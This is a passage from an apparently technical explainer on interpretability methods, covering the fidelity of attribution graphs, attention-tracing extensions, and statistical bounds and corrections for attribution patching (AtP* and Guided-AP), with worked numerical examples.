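In a broader test, the researchers switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The Spearman correlation between influence and the absolute size of these changes was 0.72. This is good evidence about the order of the effects but not about their sizes. It isn't evidence about their signs either, because both quantities are absolute values.

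Size did enter the last test, which compared how the local replacement model and the original responded to the same perturbation. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If r is the length of the predicted response divided by the length of the true one, then

normalised squared error = 1 + r² − 2r × cosine.

If we treat the averages as describing a single perturbation, we get r = 1 or r = 0.6, so the predicted response could be exactly the right length or 40% too short. Rescaling it hardly helps in either case, because even the best length, r = 0.8, leaves an error of 0.36. One layer after the perturbation, most of the error comes from a difference in direction.

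In later layers, the errors in magnitude became the larger problem. The directions grew steadily less similar with each layer, but the researchers describe the effect on magnitudes as "catastrophically detrimental", and this effect was worse for larger transcoders. They suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are the cause. The original model rescales a perturbed activation at each layer according to its new length, while the local replacement model keeps using the old length.

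*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to the whole approach because a transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, and two different mechanisms can both pass that test. Ameisen and colleagues agree that even perfect reconstruction on the training data wouldn't guarantee the same mechanism, so they intervene on the original model. Those interventions answer much of the objection for claims about the direction of an effect, but less of it for claims about shares, because every percentage in a graph is a percentage of a total computed in the replacement model.

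### Later attribution graphs

The 2025 graphs take attention patterns as given. When Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the prompt without explaining why the model had attended to that option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

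Two designs that kept the transcoders accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead. With this change, attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt.

Their interventions again confirmed the direction of the effects. Haiku completes a passage about visiting "Aunt Sally" by repeating "Sally" after a second "Aunt". When the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the relevant attention scores, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. But they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. A head's contribution to an edge is therefore a poor guide to how large an effect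 disabling that head will have.

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1, an image-generation model. For 86 target features, the researchers compared the influence of earlier features in the graph with the effect of removing them from the original model. They report about the same fidelity as Ameisen and colleagues did, but they also compared absolute values. They acknowledge that the targets came from their case studies and aren't an independent sample. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary work on using a feature's downstream connections to predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Such predictions help researchers choose features but don't give the size of their effects.

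Comparing the graphs of two model versions is especially risky because features depend on the transcoder as well as the model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became more specific as transcoders grew. Suppose one feature has an edge weight of 0.6 in the old version's graph, and a larger transcoder for the new version splits it into three features with edges of 0.2 each. The strongest edge appears to have shrunk by two thirds, although the pathway is as strong as before.

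### Bounding what a screen has missed

Researchers can support claims about size by adding some exact measurements. For claims of absence, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components to bound the effect of any component that AtP* missed. For each component, they subtract the average change in runs that leave it unpatched from the average change in runs that patch it. If effects are additive, the other components contribute equally to both averages in expectation, so the difference estimates the component's own effect.

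Suppose the difference for one head is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. The head's absolute effect is then below 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.03 = 0.09 with about 99% confidence. The researcher calculates this limit for every component outside the top 1,024 and applies the largest of these limits to all of them. This requires no correction for the number of components. If the largest limit is too low, then the limit for the component with the largest effect must also be too low, which happens at most 1% of the time.

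Kramár and colleagues plotted these limits at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. On a single pair of prompts, the test found the largest missed component fairly early. When they averaged over many pairs, there was no large missed component to find, and the limit kept falling as they added runs. This took much less computation per pair than patching the top 1,024 components exactly.

The test assumes that effects roughly add up, but self-repair violates this. It also assumes that the changes are approximately normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap test as a safer alternative, though it takes more computation.

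The limit applies to each component separately, so it doesn't cover the first row of the earlier table. With a limit of 0.09, 10,000 components could in principle have a total effect of 900. A researcher can check their net effect by patching all of them together in one run per prompt, which also captures any interactions between them.

Over many prompts, the limit applies to the absolute value of a component's average effect. A head that raises the output by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the others has an average effect of zero, so if AtP* misses this head, the test won't detect the mistake. AtP* is more likely to rank such a head highly because it averages absolute values.

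### Measuring a random sample

Exact patching on a random sample of components can bound how many components have large effects. If none of 300 randomly chosen neurons has an effect above 0.01, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all neurons do. In a layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons, that still allows about 143 of them, and any one could have a very large effect. Random sampling is therefore a good way to describe typical components but a poor way to rule out rare ones with large effects.

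Samples can also estimate a total, but the uncertainty grows with the number of components. Suppose a researcher patches 400 of 10,000 neurons and finds a mean effect of 0.0001 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The estimated total is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The standard error of the mean is 0.002/√400 = 0.0001, so the standard error of the total is also 1. A 95% interval for the total runs from about −1 to 3, so even its sign is uncertain.

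### Fitting a slope to exact measurements

Researchers can also use exact measurements of some components to correct the scores of the rest. The simplest correction multiplies every score by a constant. If x is a score and y the matching exact effect, the constant that minimises the squared error is Σxy/Σx², summed over the measured components.

Suppose a researcher patches four heads exactly. The table shows two possible sets of results for the same scores.

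| Head | Score | Exact effect, uniform error | Exact effect, varying error | Score × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The fitted slope is 2 in both cases, since Σx² is 0.30 and Σxy is 0.60. If the error is uniform, doubling the scores corrects them all. A fifth head with a score of 0.25 would then get a corrected score of 0.5, which the researcher could reasonably use in a claim about a threshold.

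If the errors vary, doubling the scores lowers the mean absolute error only from 0.375 to 0.275. It increases head B's error, because that score had the wrong sign. Doubling also doesn't change any ratio or share, so head D still accounts for 40% of the total, but its true share is 0.9/1.7, or 53%.

The slope alone therefore doesn't show whether the correction worked. The researcher also has to look at the remaining errors, which are typically about 0.4 in the second case. A corrected score of 0.5 for the fifth head then has a margin of roughly 0.8 either way, so even its sign is uncertain.

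### Learning corrections with Guided-AP

Errors that vary between components can still be corrected if each component's error is consistent across prompts. Zhang and colleagues' Guided-AP method relied on this consistency. It used attention heads' errors on a pilot sample of a few factual prompts to correct the heads' average scores on new ones.

A researcher could instead ignore the scores and average the exact effects from the few measured prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this gave 6 to 15 times as much error as correcting the scores, probably because effects vary more between prompts than the scores' errors do. Suppose a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts and the score's error has one of 0.05. With 25 measured prompts, the standard error is 0.1 for the average effect but only 0.01 for the average error. The rest of the corrected estimate comes from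 the scores, which are available for every prompt.

The method fits one model to correct the score and another to estimate the size of the remaining error, because the correction depends on the error's sign while the choice of which heads to patch exactly depends on its size. If a head's error is +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half, the average error is zero and the score needs no correction. But the score is still off by 0.3 on every prompt, so a researcher who needs the head's effect on a particular prompt should patch that head exactly.

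Guided-AP estimates a shift from its pilot sample. On single prompts, this shift lowered the error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch the highest-scoring neurons exactly. It lowered the error by 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where the method measured only about 1% of each layer's neurons. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma-2-9B, so lower error didn't mean a better ranking.

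Zhang and colleagues also set a tolerance in advance, an average error of at most 1% of the summed absolute effects. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP met it for names (0.94%) and for matching verbs to their subjects (0.71%), but not for facts (1.20%). Another way to meet the tolerance is to patch the highest-scoring neurons exactly until the error is small enough. Guided-AP was about eight times faster than this for names, but slower for verbs.

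A limit on the summed error is useful for claims about groups of neurons. If the absolute effects on a prompt add up to 10 and the limit is 1%, the errors add up to at most 0.1, so the estimated total for any group is within 0.1 of the true total. A researcher could then confidently distinguish a group total of 4 from a total of 2, but the estimate for a single neuron with an effect of 0.04 could still have the wrong sign. The totals also combine individually measured effects, and Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate individual effects don't imply a faithful circuit when many components change together.

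Zhang and colleagues could calculate these errors because they had patched every neuron exactly. Someone using Guided-AP on a new behaviour would have to estimate the error from a fresh random sample of neurons, because the method has already fitted its correction to the pilot neurons.
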